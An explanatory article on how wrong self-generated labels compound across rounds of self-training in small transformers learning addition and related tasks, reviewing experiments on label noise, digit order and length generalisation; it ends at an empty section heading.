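# Error avalanches in iterative self-training: how wrong answers to n-digit problems degrade performance on longer ones

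## How a model trains itself on longer and longer problems

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on its own answers, usually over several rounds. A model that can solve easy problems answers slightly harder ones, trains on those answers as if they were correct, and then moves on to still harder problems. Nobody corrects the answers, so if some are wrong, the next version of the model learns the mistakes and may make more of them in the next round. An error avalanche is the growth of such mistakes from round to round until performance collapses.

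Much of the controlled work on this problem uses addition and small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Addition suits these experiments because the number of digits measures difficulty exactly and a line of code can compute the true sum at any length. Experimenters can therefore count the mistakes in answers that the model cannot check.

### Sums longer than any in training

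Length generalisation is solving problems longer than any seen in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on 10-digit additions and testing on 20-digit ones. Transformers mostly fail this test, even though the addition method taught in school works at any length by repeating one step for every column. When Zhou and colleagues trained standard transformers from scratch on ordinary addition, accuracy was no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than the training problems. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, in this work usually a single character.) Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, found that their models struggled even with a single length left out of the middle of the training range.

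The usual score in these experiments is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every token is right. A 50-digit sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole $t$-digit answer right with probability $p^t$, which falls as $t$ grows. With $p = 0.999$, that is 98.9% for 11 digits and 90.5% for 100; with $p = 0.99$, it is 89.5% and 36.6%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for tasks of $t$ steps, as a simplification, since real models' accuracy changes from step to step.

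### Forward and reverse addition

Forward addition writes the answer the usual way, with the most significant digit first. Reverse addition writes the least significant digit first, so the answer to 128 + 367 is 594 instead of 495. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right and cannot go back, so it has to compute the first digit it writes before the others.

Zhou and colleagues give the example 381 + 619 = 1000. If the last digit of 619 is lowered by one, the sum becomes 999. Every digit of the answer changes, including the leading digit, which a model doing forward addition must write first. In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the digits of a sum from most to least significant needs all the digits of both numbers to write even the first digit. If it starts from the least significant digit instead, it needs only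 the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one.

The carry is not written down anywhere, but the model can recover it from what is. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, counted from the units, $c_i$ the carry into that column and $s_i$ the digit of the sum. Then

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ exactly when } a_i + b_i > s_i.$$

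The second rule holds because a column that produces a carry has $a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 10$, so $a_i + b_i$ is at least 9 more than $s_i$, while in a column without one $a_i + b_i$ cannot exceed $s_i$. After the units column, each digit of a reversed answer therefore depends on five earlier tokens: two digits from the current column, two from the previous column, and the answer digit just written, which Zhou and colleagues compare to a built-in scratchpad. The number is five whether the sums have 3 digits or 300. Golowich, Jelassi and Brandfonbrener (2025) single out this kind of structure in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. In their theory, an idealised transformer generalises to longer inputs as long as each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones.

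The model still has to find the right five tokens, and they are further away as the numbers grow. Zhou and colleagues got addition to generalise only after adding index hints, which are letters in front of the digits that show which digits belong to the same column.

Forward addition works better than the lemma suggests. A column passes an incoming carry along only when its two digits add up to 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. With random digits, a carry therefore travels through $k$ further columns with probability $10^{-k}$, and a model that looks only a few columns ahead will get most random sums right. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, both orders generalised to longer random sums when the model was given index hints. On sums whose carry ran through more columns than any in training, reverse addition still generalised, but forward addition did not generalise at all.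 Training on a deliberate mix of short and long carries later fixed much of this failure in forward addition.

Reversal also speeds up learning at a fixed length, at least for sums of two numbers. Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on sums of up to three digits. In the forward format, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When they reversed only the answer, it went from almost no success to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. However, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a model of the same size to add four numbers below 1,000 and found that it converged faster in the forward format and learned the leading digits first in either format. Their comparison covers only the lengths seen in training, so it doesn't affect the argument about longer sums, but it does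 mean that whether reversal makes learning easier depends on the task.

### The loop

A model that fails on 20 digits after training on 10 may still get most 11-digit sums right. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a later paper with the same first author, built a self-training procedure on that margin:

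1. Train a first model, $M_0$, on the starting data $D_0$, which consists of short problems with correct answers.
2. In round $r$, draw new problems one digit longer than the longest so far, and let the previous model, $M_{r-1}$, answer them. These answers are the self-labels. The problems together with their self-labels form the dataset $D_r$.
3. Train on everything accumulated so far, $D_0 \cup D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_r$. The result is $M_r$.
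4. Add another digit and go back to step 2, with $M_r$ now supplying the answers.

In symbols,

$$D_r = \{(x_i, M_{r-1}(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{N_r},$$

where $x_i$ is a problem, $N_r$ is the number of new problems, and the model's answer $M_{r-1}(x_i)$ stands where a supervised dataset would have the true sum. Lee and colleagues shift the indices by one between sections of their paper. In the convention above, $M_r$ is always the first model to train on $D_r$, and $M_{r-1}$ is always the model that labelled it.

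The model is a small transformer with six layers, six attention heads per layer and about 14 million parameters. It follows the design of Meta's Llama models but omits positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. An encoding learned on short inputs may not work on long ones, so leaving it out removes one obstacle to longer sums. Every character is a token. The training loss counts only the answer, and the model always outputs the most probable token, so each problem gets a single self-generated label.

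In reverse addition, which here means that both operands and the answer are reversed, the main run starts with 10,000 training steps on 2 million correct examples of 1 to 16 digits. Each round then adds 50,000 new problems, one digit longer, and trains for 1,500 steps. Forward addition starts with examples of 1 to 10 digits and takes 3,000 steps per round.

The mix of old and new data determines how strongly a wrong label affects training. If the procedure drew examples evenly, the 50,000 self-labels of round 1 would make up about 2% of the training data. Lee and colleagues instead draw from the newest dataset with 50% probability, so that the model trains enough on the new length. An 11-digit or 17-digit self-label in $D_1$ is then forty times as likely to be drawn as any one of the 2 million correct examples. In the reverse-addition run, with 1,024 examples per training step, each new self-label,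 right or wrong, is drawn about fifteen times in its first round.

The loop also never relabels old problems. $D_1$ keeps the answers that $M_0$ gave, even if $M_5$ could answer the same problems more accurately. The correct examples in $D_0$ stay in the training data permanently, but they cover only short sums. They can counteract a wrong 11-digit label only indirectly, through whatever general method the model has learned from them.

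The loop works only if $M_0$ can already solve some problems one step longer than those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues name multiplication without intermediate steps as a case where it cannot. Addition can be another. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14.2 million parameters on forward addition of 3 to 7 digits, then raised the length by two digits per round for eight rounds. Labelling the longer sums directly, as in step 2, brought little or no improvement. Their set-up differs from the successful reverse-addition runs in digit order, step size and the range of the starting data, so it is unclear which difference explains the result.

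Test scores can overstate how well the models add. Randomly drawn operands seldom produce long carries, so both the self-labelled data and an ordinary test set consist mostly of easier sums. Lee and colleagues built a separate test with carries of every length and ran it on models that had started with 1- to 10-digit sums and gone through ten rounds of self-training. Reverse addition stayed nearly perfect at every carry length, but forward addition fell to 80% accuracy when the carry ran through all 20 columns.

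### One wrong sum, followed through two rounds

Suppose the starting data stop at 10 digits, so in round 1 $M_0$ generates answers to 11-digit addition problems, writing the digits of each answer in reverse order. The numbers here are made up. One of the 50,000 problems is 52814307269 + 31460925418.

| | Usual order | As the model reads or writes it |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 52814307269 | 96270341825 |
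| Second number | 31460925418 | 81452906413 |
| True sum | 84275232687 | 78623257248 |
| Self-label | 8275232687 | 7862325728 |

$M_0$ gets nine columns right, skips the 4, writes the final 8 and stops. This slip is typical, since Lee and colleagues found that their models mostly dropped digits near the end of the answer. In reverse order the end holds the most significant digits, so one missing digit makes the self-label about ten times too small.

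The pair goes into $D_1$ unchecked. Training then makes each token of the label more probable given the problem and the label's preceding tokens. The first nine tokens train the model to add correctly. The tenth trains it to write 8 where the sum has a 4, and the label then trains it to end the answer one digit early. So most of a wrong label is good training material, and the errors come at the end, where a longer sum requires the model to keep going.

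A single label like this among 50,000 would hardly matter. But if $M_0$ is right on 98% of 11-digit sums, $D_1$ contains 1,000 wrong self-labels. If most of them skip a digit near the end, they form a pattern that $M_1$ can learn alongside addition.

In round 2, $M_1$ labels 12-digit problems. Adding a 4 to the front of the first number above and a 2 to the front of the second makes the true sum 684275232687, or 786232572486 in reverse. If $M_1$ has learned the skip, it writes 78623257286, again without the 4. This label enters $D_2$ along with others that are wrong because 12-digit sums are new to $M_1$, which would have gotten some of them wrong whatever its training labels. If these new mistakes affect 2% of the problems and the learned skip affects another 2%, $D_2$ has 2,000 wrong labels, compared with 1,000 in $D_1$. Half of $M_2$'s training examples come from $D_2$.

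The skipped-digit error need not carry over to $D_2$. $D_1$ also holds 49,000 correct labels, which include the digit that the wrong ones omit. $M_1$ may memorise the 1,000 wrong answers as exceptions and add correctly everywhere else. In that case, $D_2$ contains only new mistakes, and the skipped-digit error disappears after one round.

### Error avalanches

The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023), in which a language model teaches itself addition from its own step-by-step solutions. Zhang and Parkes define "error avalanching" as the rapid compounding of "small errors or inaccuracies in a model's output". It happens because each version of the model learns from the previous version's outputs and amplifies its mistakes. They write that, if unchecked, it severely degrades performance within a few rounds. Lee and colleagues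 use "error avalanche" for the same process in their loop.

Model collapse is the degradation of a generative model trained repeatedly on its own outputs, whether or not the problems get harder, though Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of the term in 28 papers. An error avalanche arises on problems that grow from round to round and have answers that can be marked right or wrong. Mistakes can also compound within a single answer or conversation. Sinha and colleagues, for example, found that language models answering without prior reasoning erred more often when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. The model's parameters stay fixed in such cases, whereas an avalanche passes from one model to the next through the training data.

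The measure to track in this loop is label accuracy, the share of self-labels in $D_r$ that are correct. An avalanche is a fall in label accuracy that earlier wrong labels help to cause. Label accuracy can also fall because longer answers have more digits to get wrong. A model with a steady 99.9% accuracy on every digit would see its label accuracy fall from 98.9% at 11 digits to 90.5% at 100, even if every label it had trained on were correct. Distinguishing an avalanche from this ordinary decline therefore requires a second run over the same lengths, with either better labels or deliberately corrupted ones.

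## What happens when self-labels are used unfiltered

Lee and colleagues ran the loop without a filter on seven tasks. The model kept solving longer problems throughout the experiment in reverse addition, string copying and string reversal, but its accuracy fell on the other four tasks.

| Task | Starting data | Increase per round | Outcome without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 1–16 digits | 1 digit | Near-perfect up to about 100 digits |
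| String copying | 1–10 symbols | 1 symbol | Perfect beyond 120 symbols |
| String reversal | 1–10 symbols | 1 symbol | Perfect beyond 120 symbols |
| Forward addition | 1–10 digits | 1 digit | Collapse within 10 rounds |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5-by-5 digits | 1 digit in one of the numbers | 13.7% on 6-by-6 digits after 7 rounds |
| Shortest path in a maze, longer paths | 1–9 hops, 30 nodes | 1 hop | Label accuracy falls, then collapse |
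| Shortest path in a maze, more nodes | 10–30 nodes, 9 hops | 3 nodes | Gradual decline |

At one digit per round, going from 16 to 100 digits takes roughly 80 rounds. Copying and reversal ran for about 100 rounds of 500 training steps each. By the end, the model had trained on strings of about 110 symbols and could handle more than 120. Forward addition trained for longer in each round, but it began to lose accuracy after a few rounds and had collapsed by the tenth.

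### Why some tasks hold up

The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because forward addition started from 10 digits and reverse addition from 16. But this difference can't be the main reason for the gap, because the reverse-addition models in the carry test also started from 10 digits and were still nearly perfect on 20-digit sums after ten rounds.

The order of the digits matters more, because reverse addition, like copying, needs only a few earlier tokens at each step, while forward addition may need all of them. Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations imitate what a transformer can compute. Their program for forward addition is much longer than the one for reverse addition.

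When a model generalises well on a task, unfiltered self-training becomes safer over successive rounds. Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the newest training length the model solved with over 99% accuracy. In copying and reverse addition, this number grew with further rounds. A model that can reliably add numbers ten digits longer than any it has trained on will make hardly any mistakes on numbers one digit longer, so its self-labels will contain few errors that could start an avalanche. Unfiltered self-training therefore seems to work best on tasks where the model makes the fewest mistakes. Of two pretrained Llama models trained this way on reverse addition, the one with 3 billion parameters extrapolated further than the one with 1 billion.

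Multiplication has no such margin, since five models averaged only 31% on 5-by-6-digit problems before any self-training. The answers are also long, because the model writes out a partial product for every digit of the second number, along with running totals. In this format, a correct 5-by-5 answer takes 85 characters and a 6-by-6 answer takes 121, whereas one more digit in a sum adds a single character. If every character were independently right with the same probability, 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6 problems would correspond to 98.4% accuracy per character. The same per-character accuracy would give 89% on a sum with a seven-digit answer. So the model may do most of the individual steps correctly and still produce labels that are mostly wrong.

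Longer answers can't fully explain the decline in accuracy. Accuracy also fell when Lee and colleagues added nodes to the mazes but kept the correct path at nine hops, which made the maze descriptions longer but the answers no longer than those in the starting data.

The failed runs of Shin and colleagues were not avalanches, because the models had no accuracy to lose and the loop never started. Their first model scored 0% on forward sums of 8 to 23 digits, and it still scored 0% at every length above 7 after eight rounds of direct self-training. The same happened in a navigation task, where the model never solved a grid with more than one room. The third task was to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The first model already averaged 59.8% on strings of 11 to 83 symbols, and unfiltered self-training raised that to 75.9%. A model can improve even when its labels are far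 from perfect, at least on a task like this one, where the answer is always one symbol and one number.

### Does the main plot show an avalanche?

Lee and colleagues present a scatter plot for reverse addition in which each point is one round. The horizontal axis shows the accuracy of the $n$-digit self-labels that $M_{r-1}$ generated for $D_r$, and the vertical axis shows the accuracy of $M_r$, which trained on those labels, on $(n+1)$-digit sums. Most points lie below the diagonal, meaning $M_r$ was usually less accurate on the longer sums than its training labels were on the shorter ones. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence for the avalanche, in which errors in $n$-digit labels spread to $(n+1)$-digit sums.

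The two axes show scores from consecutive rounds, each on sums one digit longer than any the model has trained on. $M_{r-1}$ has trained on sums of up to $n-1$ digits and answers $n$-digit ones, while $M_r$ has trained on up to $n$ digits and answers $(n+1)$-digit ones. A point below the diagonal means that the score fell from one round to the next, and wrong labels are only one possible reason.

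Another possible explanation is that longer sums are harder, even after training on correct answers. $M_r$ also starts from the weights of $M_{r-1}$, so a weak model would probably have a weak successor even if someone replaced all its labels with true sums. Finally, accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when label accuracy is already 99.9%, random variation can lower the next score much more than it can raise it.

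If every label were correct and the model kept a steady 99.9% accuracy per digit, it would get 97.9% of 21-digit answers and 97.8% of 22-digit answers right, so the points would lie just below the diagonal. A larger drop requires accuracy per digit to fall as well.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a reason why it might. A transformer uses attention to pick out the earlier tokens it needs, and in a long sum it should ignore nearly all of them. In their model, attention is slightly off for every token in the context, and the small errors add up. Because the same few digits keep recurring, the errors tend to point in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token only once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. This leads to a formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$:

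$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $\Gamma$ is the ordinary gamma function, $r$ is a noise rate, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For $q = 2$ the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With an illustrative value of $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 99.8% at length 40, 98.2% at length 50 and 63% at length 100. If digits failed independently, a model with 98.2% accuracy at length 50 would still have 96.4% at length 100. So a model's accuracy can stay near 100% over a long range of lengths and then fall quickly, even if the model has never trained on a wrong label.

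Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fit well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that Pro switches methods depending on the length, and its results did fit the formula when they prescribed a digit-by-digit method. These models had fixed parameters, whereas each round of the self-training loop trains on longer sums, which could lower the noise rate. The formula therefore explains why one model makes more mistakes as sums get longer, but it doesn't predict whether $M_r$ will do worse one digit ahead than $M_{r-1}$ did.

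Experiments with correct labels give mixed evidence on that question. One shows that an extra digit can ruin accuracy even when every training label is correct. In Shintani (2026), *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, a tiny transformer trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums got 92% of them right, but only 0.02% of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. When the sums it had learned were written with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007, it got 0.08% right.

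Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, which comes from a different group than the 2023 paper. They used reverse addition with index hints and true answers throughout. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20 digits generalised to 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Training on longer sums made the next length easier, as it did in the successful runs of Lee and colleagues. If that is normal for reverse addition, a fall from round to round needs explaining, and bad labels are an obvious candidate.

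Settling this would require a comparison run on true answers, which the plot doesn't include, but Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that is fairly close. They trained ten first models on reverse addition of 1 to 10 digits, each with a different random seed, and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit problems. Every run then trained on the same total number of 11-digit examples, so examples in the smaller sets were repeated more often.

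For models with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, more self-labels led to worse results on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums. The more accurate models showed no clear trend. This comparison keeps the length of the sums and the first model the same, so neither longer sums nor a weaker first model explains the drop. The share of wrong labels also stays about the same, but the number of different mistakes grows. At 97% accuracy, 10,000 labels contain about 300 wrong ones, and a million contain about 30,000. Plausibly, the model can memorize 300 mistakes as exceptions, while 30,000 teach it to make similar mistakes on new sums. In multiplication, using five times as many unfiltered labels per round also made performance worse.

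This is better evidence of harm from self-labels than the plot is. Because it covers only one round, it doesn't show the harm growing, which is why experiments with injected errors matter.

### What the mistakes look like

Besides skipping digits near the end of the answer, the models write wrong digits. Lee and colleagues separated the two kinds of error with a string-matching algorithm, but the classification is only a best guess because one skipped digit shifts every digit after it. Wrong digits were most often off by one, the error a missed or invented carry would produce.

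In reverse addition, a growing share of the wrong answers were too short as the rounds went on. In multiplication, most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had left out one or more intermediate steps. As in the skipped-digit example, training on these answers teaches the model to stop early, so this kind of mistake seems especially likely to spread.

The short answers also appear without self-training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found them in models trained only on correct sums. With most position encodings, these models failed to locate the start or end of the addition and stopped too soon. Models trained on up to 10 digits and tested on 11 often summed digits next to the correct ones.

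With FIRE, an encoding that learns how the distance between tokens should affect attention, the errors were instead spread fairly evenly over the answer. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of wrong answers contained just one wrong digit. The models of Lee and colleagues had no position encoding, so their skipped digits may be due as much to that design as to addition. A model with FIRE might train on a less regular set of mistakes.

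Long carries probably aren't the main cause of the collapse. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found wrong answers about equally often with and without carries. Long carries are also too rare to matter much, since only about three of 50,000 random 20-digit problems contain a carry that runs through at least five further columns.

The models in Lee and colleagues' carry test had trained on at most 19 digits, so no training problem could contain a carry through 20 columns. The reverse-addition model's near-perfect result therefore suggests that it had learned the carry rule itself. The forward model that fell to 80% must have come from a filtered run, since the unfiltered one had collapsed by the tenth round. A forward-addition model can thus stay accurate on random sums but weak on rare ones, without that weakness growing into an avalanche or going away.

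### Differences between random seeds

Runs of the same experiment can end very differently depending on the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights or the order of its training data. In the label-quantity experiment, the seed determined which of the ten first models started above 98% accuracy on 11 digits and which started below. In multiplication, five models trained on identical data with different seeds varied widely on problems beyond 5-by-5 digits.

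The variation also occurs without self-training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same 1- to 40-digit sums in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the data also made a large difference, although some initial weights gave good results with almost any order.

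In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from hundreds of random seeds on reverse addition with index hints, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one generalising well and the other poorly. Larger models landed in the successful cluster more often. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so they aren't just a side effect of marking a whole answer wrong for one digit.

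Luck may therefore largely determine how a self-training run turns out before the model writes its first label. A first model from the good cluster produces a clean $D_1$, and one from the poor cluster produces a bad one. This split also makes averages hard to interpret. The maze results are means over three seeds and the multiplication results are means over five, so a smooth decline in the mean could come from individual runs that fail suddenly in different rounds, a pattern closer to an avalanche.

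### Mistakes the model remembers

The loop never corrects an old label, but a later model can still correctly answer a problem that an earlier one got wrong. Lee and colleagues collected the 19-digit problems that one model had labelled incorrectly and tested later models on them. The later models' accuracy on these problems fell over further rounds.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. But with the settings of the main reverse-addition run, a label is drawn only about once every three rounds after its first round, because it is then one of more than 2 million examples that share half of the training draws. Newer labels with the same kind of mistake may be partly responsible.

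A model can memorize a wrong answer without getting worse at other problems. Lee and colleagues report that models often went on to solve longer sums while treating the wrong examples as outliers. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined a model's internals to see how this is possible. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had random answers that were wrong in every digit. They tracked the first digit of the answer because the model completes the rest almost perfectly once that digit is right.

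By training step 4,000, the model gave the true digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong ones. By the end of training it reproduced almost all of the wrong labels and still answered almost all new sums correctly. The model was still adding, and it overwrote the result only for the sums it had memorised. When Du and colleagues read out its prediction at an intermediate layer, they found the true digit in about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit in about a tenth. One layer later, the memorised digit had replaced the true one in almost all of them.

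This explains how a model can memorize a wrong 19-digit label without it affecting 20-digit sums. The explanation applies less well to systematic errors, such as skipping a digit near the end, which matter most for an avalanche because a model can repeat them on sums it has never seen. Du and colleagues used random label noise, which has no pattern to extend to new sums, and they tested only wrong-label rates of 2%, 5% and 10% at a single length.

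A model that has learned the right method can still produce bad labels if most of its training answers are wrong. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies arithmetic modulo a fixed number, where the answer is the remainder after division. Even with about 80% wrong labels, models could recover the correct rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it. In self-training, only the model's final output becomes a label for the next round.

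## How much injected error a round can absorb

In ordinary self-training, a weak model may have a weak successor whether or not its labels do any harm. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the labels by corrupting some of them on purpose. They start two runs from the same model, with the same problems, and vary only the number of corrupted labels. If the run with more corrupted labels produces a worse model, the added errors caused the difference.

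This makes injection stronger evidence of causation than a plot of runs observed without intervention. However, the experimenters choose what the errors look like and which problems get them, and a model's own errors may differ in both respects.

### Four kinds of corrupted labels

Lee and colleagues injected four kinds of noise into reverse addition. Uniform noise replaces the whole answer with a random number. The other three imitate mistakes the models made on their own, mainly digits off by one and digits missing near the end. The table shows each kind applied to the earlier 11-digit example, with the random choices made up for illustration.

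| Noise | Change to the label | Label as the model writes it | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78623257248 | 84275232687 |
| Uniform | Random number of the same length | 30951846275 | 57264815903 |
| Perturb | Last three digits go up or down by 1 | 78623257339 | 93375232687 |
| Drop-digits | One, two or three of the last three digits disappear | 7862325728 | 8275232687 |
| Drop-perturb | Perturb first, then drop digits | 7862325739 | 9375232687 |

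Uniform noise corrupts the most digits per label, about nine in ten. The other kinds of noise change at most the last three digits.

Lee and colleagues corrupted varying shares of the labels in round 5 or round 20, ran the loop for five more rounds and then measured accuracy. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy crashed. The patterned errors were more harmful than uniform noise, and the model tolerated more noise in round 20 than in round 5. The paper's text does not give a value for the threshold. A value would be hard to apply to other settings anyway, because the experiment covers one task, one small model design and two injection points.

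The five-round delay matters because the corrupted dataset soon makes up very little of the training data. In the main reverse-addition run, a dataset's share drops from half to about 1% after one round. With the same settings here, a crash that persists five rounds after the injection can't come mainly from further training on the injected labels.

The damage must have persisted in the model's weights, in the new labels it wrote, or in both. It counts as an avalanche only if it persisted through the labels, and a single measurement after five rounds can't distinguish these possibilities. Training one copy of the run on true answers after the injection would help separate them. If that copy recovered and the self-training copy did not, the self-labels must have kept the error going.

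A single injection is also milder than a failing run, where new mistakes arrive every round. A run can therefore probably withstand a higher error rate once than it can in every round.

### Why later rounds tolerate more

Lee and colleagues don't isolate why the model tolerates more error in round 20, but it has changed in several ways since round 5. It can solve sums further beyond its training lengths, as the unfiltered runs showed, so it depends less on the newest labels to learn the next length. It has also trained for longer, completing 40,000 steps by the end of round 20 on the main run's schedule, compared with 17,500 by the end of round 5.

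The older half of the training data also contains more long sums in later rounds. In round 5, it has 2 million short sums from the starting data and 200,000 longer sums from earlier rounds, so 9% are longer. In round 20, it has 950,000 longer sums, or 32%. If most of those earlier self-labels are correct, they give the model many more examples of long addition to offset the corrupted ones.

The patterned errors also have a simpler explanation, which is that they affect only the last three digits, however long the answer is. If the run started from 16 digits, the sums have 21 digits in round 5 and 36 in round 20, so the corrupted part shrinks from about a seventh of the answer to about a twelfth. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that the round-20 model also tolerated a surprisingly large amount of uniform noise, which corrupts the entire answer at any length.

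Whatever the reason, bad labels seem to do the most harm in early rounds, when the model is also least able to solve longer sums.

### Random labels compared with the model's own

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues compared random errors with the errors in self-labels. They trained a model on sums of 1 to 10 digits and ran eight rounds of self-training, up to 18 digits. They then built a 19-digit dataset in which each correct answer had a fixed probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 of being replaced by a random number of the same length. They trained the model on this dataset and all the earlier data, then tested it on sums of 19 and 20 digits.

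Performance held up even when 80% of the 19-digit labels were random. Lee and colleagues describe this as corrupting 80% of the training data, but only the newest dataset contained random labels. If that dataset supplied half of the training examples, as in the rest of their work, about 40% of all examples had random answers.

The model could also probably solve many 19-digit sums before it saw these labels, since it had just trained on 18-digit ones. So the result shows that random labels do little to destroy an ability the model already has. Learning a new ability from labels that are 80% random could be harder.

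With the same amount of data and training, self-labels led to worse results than randomly corrupted labels of comparable accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this to biases in the self-labels, whose mistakes follow patterns that training reinforces.

That is plausible, but the two cases may differ in other ways. Self-labels are only 50% correct if the model that wrote them gets half of the sums wrong. If training continues from that model, it starts from a weaker model than it would if a strong model were trained on randomly corrupted labels. Random replacement also affects easy and hard sums alike, so every type of sum keeps some correct labels. A model's own mistakes fall on the sums it can't do, which may be left with hardly any correct labels.

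The four-noise experiment is less open to these objections because it added either patterned or uniform errors to the same kind of run. Patterned errors were again more harmful. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the form of the errors matters as well as their number.

### Counting the correct digits

A hypothetical example shows why random errors might do so little harm. Suppose that 80% of the labels are random numbers of the right length and 20% are correct. The true first digit appears in all of the correct labels and, by chance, in a tenth of the random ones, which makes 20% + 8% = 28% of all labels. Each of the other nine digits appears in 8%. The true digit is therefore the most common target, and a model that always outputs the most probable token will write it.

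In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, then

$$P(\text{true digit}) = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad P(\text{a particular wrong digit}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{10}.$$

The difference is $1-\varepsilon$, so the true digit stays ahead until every label is random. (The figures differ slightly for the most significant digit, which can't be 0.)

The true answer's lead grows after the first digit because the model predicts each digit from the ones before it, and a label that starts correctly is probably correct throughout. Among labels whose first digit is right, 71% are fully correct, and among those whose first two digits are right, 96% are. When a random label starts with a wrong digit, its remaining digits only train the model on how to continue after that mistake, which the model never has to do when it starts correctly.

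Suppose instead that 60% of the labels skip the second-highest digit, as in the example of 8275232687, and 40% are correct. All the digits before the gap are right, so they don't help the model distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. A model that outputs the most common continuation will therefore skip the second-highest digit every time, unless it equals the next one.

Taken literally, this count implies that labels that are 20% correct can produce a model whose next labels are all correct, while labels that are 40% correct can produce one whose next labels are nearly all wrong. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether errors die out or grow. In this idealised case, that depends on whether any single mistake is more common than the right answer. If all the errors come from one fixed mistake, the tipping point is 50% accuracy.

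The errors that Lee and colleagues injected are more varied than a single repeated mistake. If perturb noise always changes a digit and is equally likely to raise or lower it, each of the two wrong values appears in half of the corrupted labels. The true digit then remains the most common until two-thirds of the labels are corrupt. Dropping one, two or three digits at random spreads the wrong labels over still more alternatives. Label counts correctly predict that patterned errors do more harm than uniformly random ones, but the thresholds in a real run also depend on how the model learns. The frequency of a systematic mistake matters in reinforcement learning too. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a grading error that caused collapse when it occurred every time but only a slight delay when it occurred half the time.

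### Evidence from image recognition

Earlier work supports the idea that the right answer only has to be the most common one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on a fixed number of correctly labelled images plus a growing number of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random.

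They also tested patterned errors, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one and some wrong classes more frequent than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most frequent wrong label was about as common as the true one. Their explanation is that when training averages over many examples, updates from random labels roughly cancel out, while updates from correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made the networks more robust.

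Lee and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own results, but their injection experiments replaced correct labels with wrong ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels and kept all the correct ones. This difference matters because Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. If the 19-digit dataset had the usual 50,000 problems, it would still have had about 10,000 correct answers at 80% noise.

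Their noise could also depend on an image's true class but not on the image itself. A self-training model's mistakes can depend on the particular sum, so an error that is rare overall may still be common on one type of problem.

### When the model memorises the noise

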